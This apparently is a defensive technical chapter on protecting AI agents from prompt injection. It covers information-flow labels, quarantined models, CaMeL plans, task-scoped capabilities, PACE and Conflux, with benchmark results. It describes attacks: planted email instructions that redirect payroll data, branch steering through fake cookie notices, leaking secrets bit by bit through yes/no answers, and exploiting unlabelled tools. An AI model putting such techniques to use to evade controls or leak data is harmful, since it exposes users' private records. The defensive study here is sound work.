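A zero budget for payroll data suits a mail-sorting task, but some tasks need both pay records and mail. Suppose a temp agency emails the payroll manager to ask how many extra shifts she will need next month. To draft a reply, her assistant has to read her team's overtime records and the agency's email in the same context. Information-flow control allows this but restricts what the assistant can do afterwards. Software outside the model labels each piece of data, passes the labels on to whatever the agent derives from it, and checks them before each tool call. Passing labels on while a program runs is called taint tracking.

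Microsoft has done much of the work on making security labels follow data through an agent, and in its tests no attack got past the rules based on those labels. That result depends on correct labels, which few data sources supply.

### Labels and how they combine

Dorothy Denning, one of the three researchers who described the tracker attack, set out the theory in 1976 in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. A lattice is a set of labels with an order and a rule for combining them. The simplest lattice for confidentiality has two labels, public and secret. Data may flow from a public place to a secret one, but not the reverse. This order is written public ⊑ secret. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result gets the join of their labels, written ⊔. The join is the least strict label that is at least as strict as both, so public ⊔ secret = secret.

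Lists of permitted readers give finer control. Removing readers from a label makes it stricter, and the join of two labels keeps only the people on both lists. If Ana, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev another, only Ben and Cara may read a text based on both. Neither original label is stricter than the other, so the order is only partial.

Integrity labels record how far to trust the source of the data. Anything that combines trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. A finer version lists the people who could have written the data. The join of two such labels merges their lists, because anyone on either list could have influenced the result. Agent systems usually give each piece of data both kinds of label. For example, the agency's email is untrusted, and only the manager and the agency may read it.

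### The reply to Marco

Microsoft illustrates the join with an employee called Alex, who asks an agent to handle unanswered email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales. Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't allowed to see them yet, has also written to Alex. Priya's email has the readers {Alex, Priya} and Marco's has {Alex, Marco}. Once the agent has read both, anything it writes gets this label:

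{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The agent therefore can't send its reply to Marco without asking Alex. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, the result would have been {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could have replied without approval.

Nobody attacked Alex in this example, so labels can also catch honest mistakes that a permission check on the mailbox would miss.

The same rule blocks a harmless reply to Marco that mentions no sales figures, because the software can't reliably tell which parts of the context shaped the model's words. The agent could have sent that reply if it had answered Marco before opening Priya's email.

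### A context label that only gets stricter

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built these rules into an agent design called FIDES. It keeps one label for the model's whole context. Each time the model sees a new tool result, the context label becomes the join of the old label and the label on that result. It can get stricter but never looser. In the payroll example, the label changes like this:

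| Step | Label on the new data | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The manager asks for a reply to the agency | trusted, public | trusted, public |
| The agent reads the team's overtime | trusted, {manager, payroll office} | trusted, {manager, payroll office} |
| The agent opens the agency's email | untrusted, {manager, agency} | untrusted, {manager} |

The agent now tries to send its reply. Before carrying out a tool call, FIDES checks the labels against the policy for that tool. Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies:

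- **Trusted action:** the agent must have decided on the call, and chosen its arguments, using trusted data only. This suits actions with consequences, such as paying a bill or deleting a file.
- **Permitted flow:** everyone who will receive the data must be on its list of readers.

The reply fails both tests, because the context is untrusted and the agency isn't on the list of readers. FIDES blocks the call, though a product could ask the manager to approve it instead. FIDES would block the GitHub attack described earlier for the same reasons, because the agent had read a stranger's issue and was trying to post private content on a public page.

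A company can require both policies for a tool or accept either one. If it accepts either, the agent may send data to a new reader as long as nothing untrusted has entered its context, on the assumption that the user wanted this. Security researchers call this robust declassification. It prevents an attacker from causing a release, but not an honest mistake. For example, the assistant could still send the team the earlier note listing everyone's overtime by name, because a context that holds only payroll data is trusted. Costa and colleagues used this looser rule for sending email in their tests. Requiring both policies would block that note, but also every message in which the manager deliberately shares a figure with someone new.

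Once the agent has opened the agency's email, its context remains untrusted for the rest of the session. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) call this gradual tightening of restrictions "label creep" and find that better system design can't fully prevent it from making agents less useful.

### Hiding data from the model that plans

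FIDES delays tightening the context label by keeping some data out of the context. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the label on each field with the context label. If a field would make the context label stricter, FIDES stores that field in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.

Suppose a user asks the agent to send her three latest emails to a colleague on Slack. The model requests the emails and gets back a variable name such as `#read_emails_0`. It then asks the messaging tool to send the contents of that variable, and FIDES inserts the text when it runs the call. The model never reads the emails, so an instruction planted in them can't influence its decision to send them. The message keeps its own label, so a policy can allow an untrusted message while requiring that the choice of recipient be trusted. FIDES can still check the recipient against the emails'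 list of readers.

If the user wants a summary instead, some model has to read the emails. FIDES uses a quarantined model, which has no tools, and stores the summary in another variable. Willison proposed this division of work in 2023 as the "dual LLM" pattern. A planted instruction can still spoil the summary, perhaps by making it empty, but the quarantined model can't send anything, and the instruction never reaches the planning model. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a variation in which the model that reads untrusted text can keep its tools, because the labels restrict what it can do with them.

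In FIDES, the planning model can also open a variable and read it directly. FIDES then adds the variable's label to the context, so the model may no longer be allowed to call some tools.

### Answers that carry one bit

Some tasks depend on what the hidden text says. A user might ask the agent to check her latest emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The planning model has to find out whether there is a request, but reading the emails would make its context untrusted.

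FIDES lets the planning model query the quarantined model and restrict the answer to a fixed type, such as yes or no. As the quarantined model generates its answer, software blocks any token that doesn't fit the type, much as PCC-SQL blocks forbidden columns. In a scheduling example, the planning model receives only "yes". It then has the quarantined model put the date, time and participants in a variable, and passes that variable to the calendar tool.

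A yes/no answer can carry at most one bit of information, so an attacker who wrote the email may be able to choose the answer but can't fit an instruction into it. A choice from a list of *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so a choice from eight possible actions carries at most three. Free text has no fixed limit. FIDES includes an answer's type in the answer's label and orders the types by how much information they can carry. A company can then let an untrusted yes/no answer influence an action that it wouldn't let untrusted free text influence.

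One bit can still do harm if a lot depends on it. In this example, the attacker can get a false meeting added to the calendar and choose its details.

The limit also applies to each answer separately. A series of *k* yes/no answers can carry *k* bits, enough to distinguish 2ᵏ possibilities, so 17 answers can identify any whole-number salary below 131,072 (2¹⁷). The type in the label doesn't show this accumulation, because the join of two yes/no labels is another yes/no label. A company would need a separate count of the answers, similar to FactGate's budget for outcomes.

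Costa and colleagues left typed answers out of the agent they tested because they found them unnecessary for most of the test tasks. Their results therefore provide no evidence about how well typed answers work in practice.

### The guarantee

Costa and colleagues show that label tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Take two versions of the stored data, *d*₁ and *d*₂, with the same public parts but different secrets, and write this as *d*₁ ≈ *d*₂. Let the agent run on *d*₁, and let *g* be the combined effect of its tool calls on the stored data. Explicit secrecy requires that

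if *d*₁ ≈ *d*₂, then *g*(*d*₁) ≈ *g*(*d*₂)

If the same tool calls run on both versions, the public parts still match afterwards, so the calls haven't copied anything secret into them.

The definition keeps the tool calls fixed, so it doesn't cover what an outsider could learn from which calls the agent makes. Suppose the assistant's rules always allow it to open the agency's booking page, but it does so only when overtime is over budget. The request contains no payroll data, but the agency can see the visit and may guess the reason.

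A stronger property, non-interference, which dates from 1982, would rule this out. It lets the agent choose its calls separately for *d*₁ and *d*₂, but still requires the public results to match. Costa and colleagues rejected it as too restrictive because, in practice, an agent that had called any tool that might read secrets could no longer call any tool that might write publicly. Explicit secrecy is a common compromise, and they point out that web browsers and TaintDroid, a privacy monitor for Android phones, also use it. *SPA* (2026) goes further in one respect, because a step in the agent's plan that depends on a condition also takes on the label of the data in that condition.

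The compromise seems reasonable against planted instructions that try to send out whole records, as happened in the incidents described earlier. It is weaker against a patient attacker who can get the agent to make many small, visible choices. It also doesn't cover clues such as timing or the size of network messages.

The guarantee assumes that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy, and that only some of the data is not. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumption and notes that it leaves attacks hidden in a tool's description out of scope.

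### The AgentDojo results

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks and 36 attacks in four simulated settings (an office workspace, travel booking, banking and Slack). They paired each task with every attack in the same setting. With the policy checks off, attacks succeeded in 152 pairs when GPT-4o ran as an ordinary agent and in 21 when it ran in FIDES. With the checks on, no attack succeeded in either setup.

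The researchers reached that zero after inspecting the results by hand. AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successful attacks on FIDES with the checks on, but the researchers found that none of them broke their policies. For every design they tested, they excluded attacks where the software had blocked the call, attacks where the policy allowed the action (such as adding a calendar entry with no guests), and attacks that only changed the text of an answer. A planted sentence can still persuade the agent to recommend a particular hotel, because FIDES marks such text as untrusted but doesn't remove it.

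The labels were also unusually good. AgentDojo doesn't come with labels, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the suite used it. A real company doesn't know in advance where an attacker will plant text. The test shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but it gives little evidence of how often the labels would be right in practice.

The policies also blocked many legitimate tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks that OpenAI's o1 completed when nobody was attacking it.

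| Design | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, checks off | 70 | 82 | 96 | 88 |
| Ordinary agent, checks on | 48 | 75 | 38 | 17 |
| FIDES, checks off | 78 | 75 | 79 | 79 |
| FIDES, checks on | 65 | 68 | 56 | 54 |

Averaged over the four settings, FIDES with the checks on completed 61% of tasks, compared with 44% for an ordinary agent under the same policies and 84% for one with no protection. The variables recovered almost half of the completion rate lost to the policies. With the checks off, FIDES was only about six points worse than the unprotected agent, so o1 coped fairly well with hidden data. GPT-4o had more trouble and often confused variable names. With the checks on, it completed 50% of tasks in FIDES and 42% as an ordinary agent.

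Better models should make fewer such mistakes, and both of these date from 2024. But a better model still can't complete a task the policy forbids. Many of the banking tasks required the agent to read a file, such as a bill, and follow the instructions in it, which the policy was meant to prevent. Costa and colleagues classified 44% of the banking tasks as dependent on the contents of the hidden data.

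Some successes were also lucky. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change her password if it found a suspicious transaction. GPT-4o couldn't see the transaction descriptions, so it called a large transaction suspicious and changed the password. AgentDojo counted this as a success.

### Asking for approval less often

Kolluri and colleagues, many of whom also worked on FIDES, argue that these comparisons are unfair to it. They say an unprotected agent that completes 84% of tasks isn't a realistic alternative, because products such as GitHub Copilot ask the user to approve most consequential actions. They therefore measured how many AgentDojo tasks an agent could complete without asking anyone. With the 2025 model o3-mini, an agent that had to ask before every consequential action completed 24% of tasks without asking. Label checks raised this to 36%, because the agent had to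 ask only when a call broke a policy, and FIDES's variables raised it to 50%.

Their own design, PRUDENTIA, reached 59%. It gives the model the labels and policies so that it can account for them when planning, and requires it to explain why it needs to open a variable. PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data, which changes the data's label to trusted. If an email lists ten jobs that each need a consequential tool call, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls.

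Endorsement saves work but makes a mistake more serious, because an instruction that the user overlooks in that email becomes trusted too. Kolluri and colleagues' assumption that people would notice and stop an attack is doubtful, since Anthropic has reported that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve about 93% of permission requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, November 2026), which extends labels to the command line, cites the 93% figure.

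Commands are harder to label than ordinary tool calls. An email tool has one obvious effect, but a single command can start other programs, open many files and contact several websites. FLOWSH runs each command in a sandbox, tracks which files and sites the command uses, and adds their labels to the context while the command runs. It holds file changes in a separate layer until it has checked them, and it blocks forbidden network requests before they leave the machine. It also stores labels with the files, so a command that opens a file later is subject to the same restrictions.

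The researchers compared FLOWSH with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee that an action was safe. On 17 office tasks, FLOWSH needed about a sixth as many approvals per completed task, but its completion rate was 8 percentage points lower. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it needed less than a twentieth as many, and its completion rate was 10 points lower. None of 19 attacks succeeded when the system ran without human approval, even though the researchers gave the attacker full control of the model's output after the injection. This is stronger evidence than a test with one style of planted text would provide, because the result doesn't depend on how well the model resists injection.

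### Labels in products in 2026

GitHub's MCP server can now attach labels to the data it returns, if the customer switches the feature on. According to pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), the documentation for GitHub's labelling code, the version of 11 May labelled only the user's own profile. A week later, the documentation listed labels for files, issues and search results. The latest documentation also covers releases, security alerts, team membership and several other kinds of data.

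Many of these rules require detailed knowledge of GitHub. The list of people who can change a public repository is labeled private because only they can see it. A list of software releases becomes private if it includes a single unpublished draft. Logs from automated jobs are always untrusted because they can contain text from outside the project. Even the engineers' accounts of the rules differ slightly. Microsoft, which worked on the feature with GitHub, describes issues in private repositories as trusted, but GitHub's code labels all issues as untrusted.

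GitHub puts one label on each result, even when a search returns items from many repositories, and labels the whole result private if any of those repositories is private. Its engineers reason that the items enter the agent's context together and the agent can copy any of them anywhere, so labeling one item "public" separately could encourage an unsafe release. This reasoning is sound if the model reads the whole result. But using a single label gives up the main advantage of FIDES's variables, which can hide the private items and leave the rest visible. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists how finely to label an agent's context as one of the field's open problems.

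GitHub's server only supplies the labels, and other software has to act on them. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line, does so when the user turns on an experimental setting called `FIDES_IFC`. It keeps a context label and checks it before certain calls to GitHub's server. Microsoft says this checking doesn't yet cover all of that server's tools, or any other MCP server.

Developers who build their own agents can use Microsoft's Agent Framework, which gained an experimental version of FIDES in May. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) demonstrates FIDES with an agent that sorts bug reports. An instruction planted in a report may still trick the agent into reading a file of passwords, but the file's private label then prevents the agent from posting them in a public comment. By default, the framework hides untrusted text from the main model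 and sends it to a quarantined model that can answer only single questions, without holding a conversation.

The framework treats any tool without a label as trusted and public. If a developer forgets to label the payroll tool, the agent can post salaries in a public comment without breaking a rule. Microsoft acknowledges this and has asked developers whether the default should be stricter. *APPA* (2026) proposes a system that provides some guarantees even when only some tools are labelled.

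### No common standard yet

Labels would be more useful if every data source and agent described them in the same way. Microsoft's prototypes send them in `_meta`, a field that MCP reserves for extra information. Software that doesn't understand the labels ignores them and keeps working, so they protect only people whose agent understands them. Microsoft has also published a gateway that adds labels for servers that don't supply them, but somebody must first describe the format of each tool's results, write a function that works out the labels, and write or choose a policy.

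MCP already lets a server describe its tools with hints, such as whether a tool only reads data. According to a March blog post (Model Context Protocol, 2026), agents must not rely on these hints unless they trust the server, because a dishonest server can claim that a tool is read-only and then delete the user's files. Security labels would have the same problem, since a dishonest server could mark an attacker's text as trusted.

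GitHub and OpenAI have drafted a proposal to add hints about trust and sensitivity to the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The group considering it has to decide whether hints should describe a tool or each result the tool returns. Live data needs labels on each result, because the same search tool can return a public issue and then a private one. A mid-2026 MCP page still listed the proposal as a draft, and MCP's list of accepted and final proposals, which runs to October 2026, includes nothing on security labels. Microsoft says it will work with the MCP community on a fuller proposal covering labels and policies.

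### What a live database would have to supply

None of these products takes its labels from a database. To use FIDES with the payroll table, the company would need a correct label on each row or field that a query returned.

Row-level security is a good starting point, but it checks only whether the person asking may see each row. A label has to list everyone who may see the row, so that the software can check the people the payroll manager might send it to. For the policy `manager = current_user`, the list is fairly easy to build, because it contains only the manager named in the row and any accounts exempt from the policy. If the policy calls a function or reads a session variable, the database might have to test the policy for every employee. It would also have to remove anyone who lacks permission for the column.

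The trust label depends on who could have written the data, which can vary within a row. In a table of sales leads, employees may enter the deal size, while anyone can submit the description through a public web form. If each field has its own label, an agent can read the deal size and leave the description hidden, but with one label for the whole row it would have to treat both as untrusted. The `sanitized` column that Summers and colleagues propose is a simple trust label for each row, though FIDES could pass unchecked rows to a quarantined model instead of withholding them.

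Totals are harder to label because they depend on every row that went into them. The strict rule gives a total the join of all those rows' labels. This works well for the manager's team, because the same people may read all eight rows. But if only the payroll office may read every row in the company, a company-wide average would be limited to that office, even if the company wants everyone to see it. Somebody has to decide when a total may have a looser label than its rows. A minimum group size could serve as the rule, but it would still allow the differencing attacks described earlier.

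Permissions also change while an agent is working, so a list of readers attached to a row can go out of date, as copied permissions in a search index can. GitHub avoids this by sending only the word "private" and leaving the agent's software to look up the current readers when the agent tries to send something. A database could do the same if it recorded which rows each label referred to and could quickly look up who can currently read them.

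Finally, the company would have to decide how to treat a table that nobody has labelled. PostgreSQL's row security shows ordinary users nothing until somebody writes a policy. Microsoft's Agent Framework treats unlabelled data as public, which is convenient for a developer trying out a new agent but could expose a payroll table that nobody has labelled.

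## What do capabilities and fixed plans add?

Security labels restrict what an agent can do with data it has already read. A company can also set limits before the agent reads anything. It can give the agent only the rights that one task needs, or make it commit to a series of steps after seeing only the user's request. An outsider's email then can't change those rights or steps, because they were set before the agent read it. This works well when someone can tell in advance what a task requires, but badly when the agent has to find that out from the data.

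### The confused deputy

In computer security, a capability is a token that names a resource and gives its holder the right to use it. A program can open a file only if it holds the token for that file. Dennis and Van Horn introduced the word in 1966 in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations*. According to *Early Capability Architectures*, they were designing a system to run several programs at once, and used capabilities to handle sharing, protection, debugging and the naming of objects.

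*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) explains the benefit of capabilities with a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, which sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, the program that translated users' code, had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

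The compiler had some rights from the user and others from Tymshare, and it couldn't specify which it was using to open a file. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two sets of rights. With capabilities, the compiler would hold a token for the statistics file, and the user would have to supply a token for the debugging file. A user without a token for the billing file couldn't get the compiler to open it by typing its name.

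A payroll assistant that queries the table through a service account is a confused deputy too, because it uses the account's rights instead of those of the employee asking. If each request came with a token that gave access only to the rows the employee may see, the assistant couldn't read any others.

Capabilities help less when the agent needs the same rights that an attacker wants to misuse. To answer the temp agency, the manager's assistant needs one token for reading her team's overtime figures and another for sending email. A planted instruction can't give the assistant a token for the director's salary, but it can cause the assistant to email the overtime figures to a stranger.

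### Two meanings of "capability"

In some agent designs, a capability is a narrow right granted for one task, much as it was for Hardy. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system for coding agents in which a trusted policy sets these rights before the agent reads any untrusted text. Software outside the model stores the rights and checks each tool call against them.

In other designs, a capability is a tag on a piece of data. CaMeL, an agent design that Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, defines capabilities as "tags assigned to each individual value that describe control and data-flow relationships" (quoted in *The LLMbda Calculus*, 2026). The tag records where the value came from and who may read it. It doesn't give the agent a right to do anything, so it is closer to a FIDES label than to Hardy's token.

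### Rights for a single task

Before a company can grant rights for one task, someone has to decide which rights the task needs. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, treat any action beyond the minimum needed for a request as privilege escalation, but acknowledge that this minimum is often unknown in advance. An administrator could work it out for a few routine jobs, but not for every question a manager might type.

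In September 2026, Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested whether a small language model could decide. The test used an invented company with six departments, 600 task descriptions and 15 permissions, such as reading a database or sending external email. Each description came with a list of the permissions the task needed. The system granted a permission only if it passed three checks:

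- **Role:** the department may hold the permission.
- **Task:** a classifier predicts from the description that the task needs it.
- **Combination:** no rule forbids it alongside another permission. For example, most departments may not combine database access with web requests.

Noyan trained the classifier on 500 of the descriptions and tested it on the other 100. Each permission was worth one to three points depending on its risk, and all 15 totaled 31 points. The department limits alone removed 27.9% of the points held by an agent with every permission, and adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%. On average, the agent kept permissions worth about 4.9 points per task, of which only about 0.5 were unnecessary.

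The 84.4% is the share of permissions the system removed, including some that tasks needed, not the share of attacks it stopped. With both checks, 23% of tasks lost at least one necessary permission. Noyan had decided beforehand that in a usable system, fewer than 10% of tasks should lose a necessary permission and average precision should be at least 0.90, meaning that about nine in ten of the permissions granted are needed. No version met both conditions. In a separate comparison of classifiers, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small 2025 model, withheld a necessary permission on 11% of tasks and granted an unnecessary one on 42%. Newer models may do better on both.

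The combination rules had no effect when the classifier was working. Without the classifier, they removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the weighted rights in three departments but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. An agent could lose web access because its department also had database access, even if the task didn't use the database.

Better classification wouldn't fix permissions that are too broad. The permission to read databases alone accounted for a quarter of the unnecessary grants and about a third of their weighted risk, and Noyan suggests splitting it by data sensitivity. In the payroll example, a question about eight people and a question about the whole company would need the same permission, so the company would still need row-level security to distinguish them.

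The classifier also needs a task description that an attacker hasn't influenced, or it will grant too much access. If the manager types "sort my mail", an email that the assistant opens later can't change the permissions. But if another agent reads the mail first and writes the task description, an attacker's email may influence what the classifier grants.

### A plan written before the data arrives

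Even with narrow rights, an ordinary agent decides how to use them after reading an attacker's text. CaMeL fixes the steps in advance. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL combines Willison's dual-model pattern with tags on data. A planning model takes the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. When the program needs information from untrusted text, the interpreter sends the text to a quarantined model that has no tools.

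Suppose the manager asks the assistant to send Ben his overtime total, using the new address in his latest email. The planning model might write this program:

```python
total = get_overtime("Ben", "last month")
message = latest_email_from("Ben")
address = ask_quarantined_model(
    "What is Ben's new address?", message, EmailAddress)
send_email(address, total)
```

Text that an attacker has planted in that email can't add a line to the program, because the planning model never reads the email. But the text can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Ben's. With the dual-model pattern alone, the program would then send Ben's overtime to the attacker.

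CaMeL's tags are meant to catch this. The interpreter tags each value, and derived values inherit the tags, much as with FIDES labels:

| Value | Source | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| `total` | payroll table | manager, payroll office, Ben |
| `message` | email | manager, Ben |
| `address` | email, through the quarantined model | manager, Ben |

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the call, its arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call. A policy for email could require the recipient to be a permitted reader of the contents. The attacker isn't one, so the interpreter blocks the email. It would also block an email to Ben's genuine new address if the company had no record that the address was his, and the manager would have to approve it.

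*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (November 2026) formally analyzes a similar leak. A quarantined model reads a user's private notes and an outsider's email, then drafts a reply. Instructions in the email make the model quote the notes, and the plan sends the reply. CaMeL-style tags mark the draft as private, so a policy can block it from being sent. But an attacker who can see the refused request and its arguments may still learn about the notes. Showing only which tool was refused is safe in this analysis.

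Because CaMeL checks policies while the program runs, a plan can do a lot of work before its last step fails. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the plan before any tool runs. It turns the program into a diagram of possible states and searches for a path that would break a rule, such as isolating a computer from the network without approval. If it finds one, it describes the path to the planning model, which can revise the program. CaMeLoT doesn't work out exactly how often each loop will run, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan. Rules that depend on actual values or readers still have to be checked while the program runs.

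### Database answers that no model reads

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) applies similar ideas to an agent that answers questions from SQL databases. In an ordinary design, the model writes a query, reads the results, writes Python code to analyse them, and repeats these steps as needed. Text planted in the database can therefore influence later queries and code. In the safer design, the model writes the query and the analysis code without seeing the results. The code then processes the results and produces the answer or chart. No model reads the rows, so text planted in them can't influence what a model writes.

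This design also limits what the agent learns. When the payroll manager asks for her team's overtime total, the code can add up the eight amounts and show her the result. The names and individual amounts never enter the model's context, so the model can't repeat them in a later email.

The method works for questions that a program can answer from known columns. One example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues is finding the distribution of salaries in a department. A program could also compare two teams' average overtime or plot five years of pay. The program would still need most of the table to make that plot, but the model wouldn't have to read it.

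The agent can no longer judge whether the results are good enough to answer the question. If half the overtime entries are in hours and the other half in money, a person looking at the rows might notice, but the program will add them together unless its author included a check. The model also can't explain a surprising total, because it hasn't seen the total or the rows used to calculate it.

Answering questions about free text requires a model to read it. If the manager asks how many exit interviews mention overtime, a quarantined model can read each interview separately and answer yes or no, and ordinary code can count the answers. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this pattern map-reduce. An instruction planted in one interview can make that interview's answer wrong, but it can't affect the others. A request for the interviews' main themes is harder because the answer is free text, and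 an attacker may be able to influence its wording.

The analysis code also needs to run in a sandbox that allows only the connections it requires. Even then, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that the code's output can reveal private data. A chart of salaries in a department of two people would reveal both salaries, even though no model had read them.

### When the next query depends on the last answer

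A fixed plan can handle some queries that depend on earlier results. If the manager asks who on her team worked the most overtime and which shifts that person had, the second query needs the name returned by the first. The program can store the name in a variable and insert it into the second query without showing it to the planning model. A loop could also run the halving search that found the largest expense in the FactGate test, because a programmer can write the rule for choosing the next threshold in advance.

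The design does worse when choosing the next question requires interpreting the first answer. Suppose the manager asks why her team's overtime rose. The agent might find that two people account for most of the increase, then check the rota and see that they were covering for a sick colleague. Or it might find identical entries and investigate whether a clerk recorded the same shift twice. An ordinary agent can follow either lead, but a planning model that has seen no data has to write a branch for each explanation it can think of, and the program will miss any others.

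*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tests plans with branches written in advance for agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance that leading models achieved without this protection. The loss is substantial, but smaller than one might expect given that the planner never sees the screen.

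An attacker can't add a branch to the program, but can make it take the wrong one. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering and demonstrate it with advertisements disguised as cookie notices, which led the agent to another website. In the overtime investigation, a misleading note in the rota could make the program take the branch for duplicate entries. This would do little harm if that branch only reported possible duplicates, but more if it deleted them.

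The standard tests hardly measure this weakness. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks required the agent to change its plan partway through. In the others, the agent can plan the steps from the request alone. To pay a bill, for example, it must read the bill and then send money. All 60 tasks in AgentDyn require replanning, and each includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a website telling the user to log in before paying. CaMeL and other defences that rely on an initial plan completed far fewer of these tasks than an unprotected agent.

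A company could let the planning model see numbers but not text. The agent could then follow some leads in the overtime records without much risk of prompt injection, but the model's context would contain the individual amounts, which the fixed program had kept out.

### PACE and the limits of the request

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) lets the agent read results and choose its next step. Before the agent starts, software turns the user's request into capabilities that limit the agent's purpose, resources, arguments and budget, and set when its rights expire. Nothing the model writes can extend these capabilities. Before each tool call, *PACE* checks whether the capabilities cover the call's effects and whether there is a recorded path from protected or untrusted data to a harmful effect.

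If the manager asks why overtime rose, her request could authorise the agent to read her team's records and reply to her. The agent could then follow any lead in those records. An instruction in the rota to email the figures elsewhere would fail because her request didn't authorise any email.

The researchers tested PACE on eight suites with three models. Across 79 combinations of model and attack type, PACE had the lowest attack success rate of all the defences in 62 and tied for lowest in 14. The table shows the results on AgentDojo and AgentDyn. Each cell gives the success rate of the most effective type of attack, followed by the share of tasks completed, both as percentages.

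| Suite and design | Qwen-3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, unprotected | 48 / 63 | 100 / 76 | 100 / 74 |
| AgentDojo, CaMeL | 0 / 35 | 28 / 60 | 36 / 57 |
| AgentDojo, PACE | 0 / 60 | 5 / 75 | 8 / 72 |
| AgentDyn, unprotected | 33 / 63 | 20 / 65 | 20 / 75 |
| AgentDyn, CaMeL | 0 / 0 | 6 / 4 | 0 / 0 |
| AgentDyn, PACE | 0 / 61 | 0 / 64 | 0 / 74 |

CaMeL's low attack success rates on AgentDyn are weak evidence of security, because it completed almost no tasks there. Its attack success rates of 28% and 36% on AgentDojo are surprising, since Li, Wen and colleagues describe the rate there as near zero. The result may depend heavily on the model, the attack and the policies, so the table is better evidence of how much usefulness CaMeL loses than of how secure it is.

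In a smaller test, an attacker could adapt the planted text after each failure. The attacker succeeded in 21 of 30 cases against an unprotected agent and in none against PACE, although with only 30 cases the true success rate against PACE could be as high as about 11%. All 30 attacks aimed at something the user's request hadn't authorised, which is the kind of attack PACE is best suited to stop. When the manager asks the assistant to answer the agency, her request authorises the email, so PACE has to check whether its contents are acceptable. It can detect protected values in several standard encodings, but it can miss a paraphrase, a translation or a value split into pieces.

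When PACE's parts were tested separately on 1,167 cases with the Qwen model, checking calls against the request provided most of the security. In the AgentDojo cases, the capability check alone reduced the attack success rate from 37% to zero, and the agent completed 65% of tasks, compared with 77% without protection. The path check alone also stopped every attack there, but the agent completed only 14% of tasks. To avoid this loss, the tested version of PACE can allow a call that fails the path check if it passes the capability check. The full mathematical guarantee covers a stricter, untested version.

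How much PACE interferes with ordinary work is also uncertain. It reduced task completion by at most three percentage points on the full test suites, but in the AgentDyn part of the smaller comparison, completion fell from 67% to 33%.

### Conflux and everyone who influenced an action

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, published in November, take the agent's authority from the company's existing permissions instead of deriving it from the request. Conflux records everyone whose information influenced an action, and allows the action only if each of them has permission to perform it. If *X* is the set of people who influenced the agent, it may perform

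Permitted(*X*) = {actions that every person in *X* may perform}

Adding a person to *X* can only shrink this set. In the paper's example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer record with a status from Ben's report. Conflux allows the update if both Ava and Ben may make it, even though the agent read Ben's report before choosing what to write. Conflux doesn't need to detect whether the report contains an attack.

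This rule would have stopped Hardy's compiler from overwriting the billing file, because the user who named the file had no right to write to it. But it would also have stopped the compiler from recording its statistics, since the user's program influenced them and the user had no right to write to the statistics file either. The payroll manager would have a similar problem if she asked her assistant to update the rota from the agency's email. The agency has no permission to change the rota, so Conflux would refuse, even though she wants the change. The design lets one person delegate a right to another, but this feature isn't switched on in the working system.

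The order of the agent's work therefore matters. If the manager also wants two employees' shifts swapped, the assistant can make the swap before it opens the agency's email. If it opens the email first, the agency counts as having influenced the swap, and Conflux blocks it. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt propose planning the order of reads and actions for this reason. But no order helps when the action depends on the outsider's information.

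The proof shows that, under five assumptions, nobody can use the agent to take an action that they couldn't take themselves. The most demanding assumption is that the system has a complete record of who influenced the model. If Ava copies an attacker's text into a new document and the system records only Ava as its author, the check leaves out the attacker. The assumption also fails if an attacker controls a gateway and withholds some messages, because the record shows who wrote the delivered messages but not who chose which ones to deliver.

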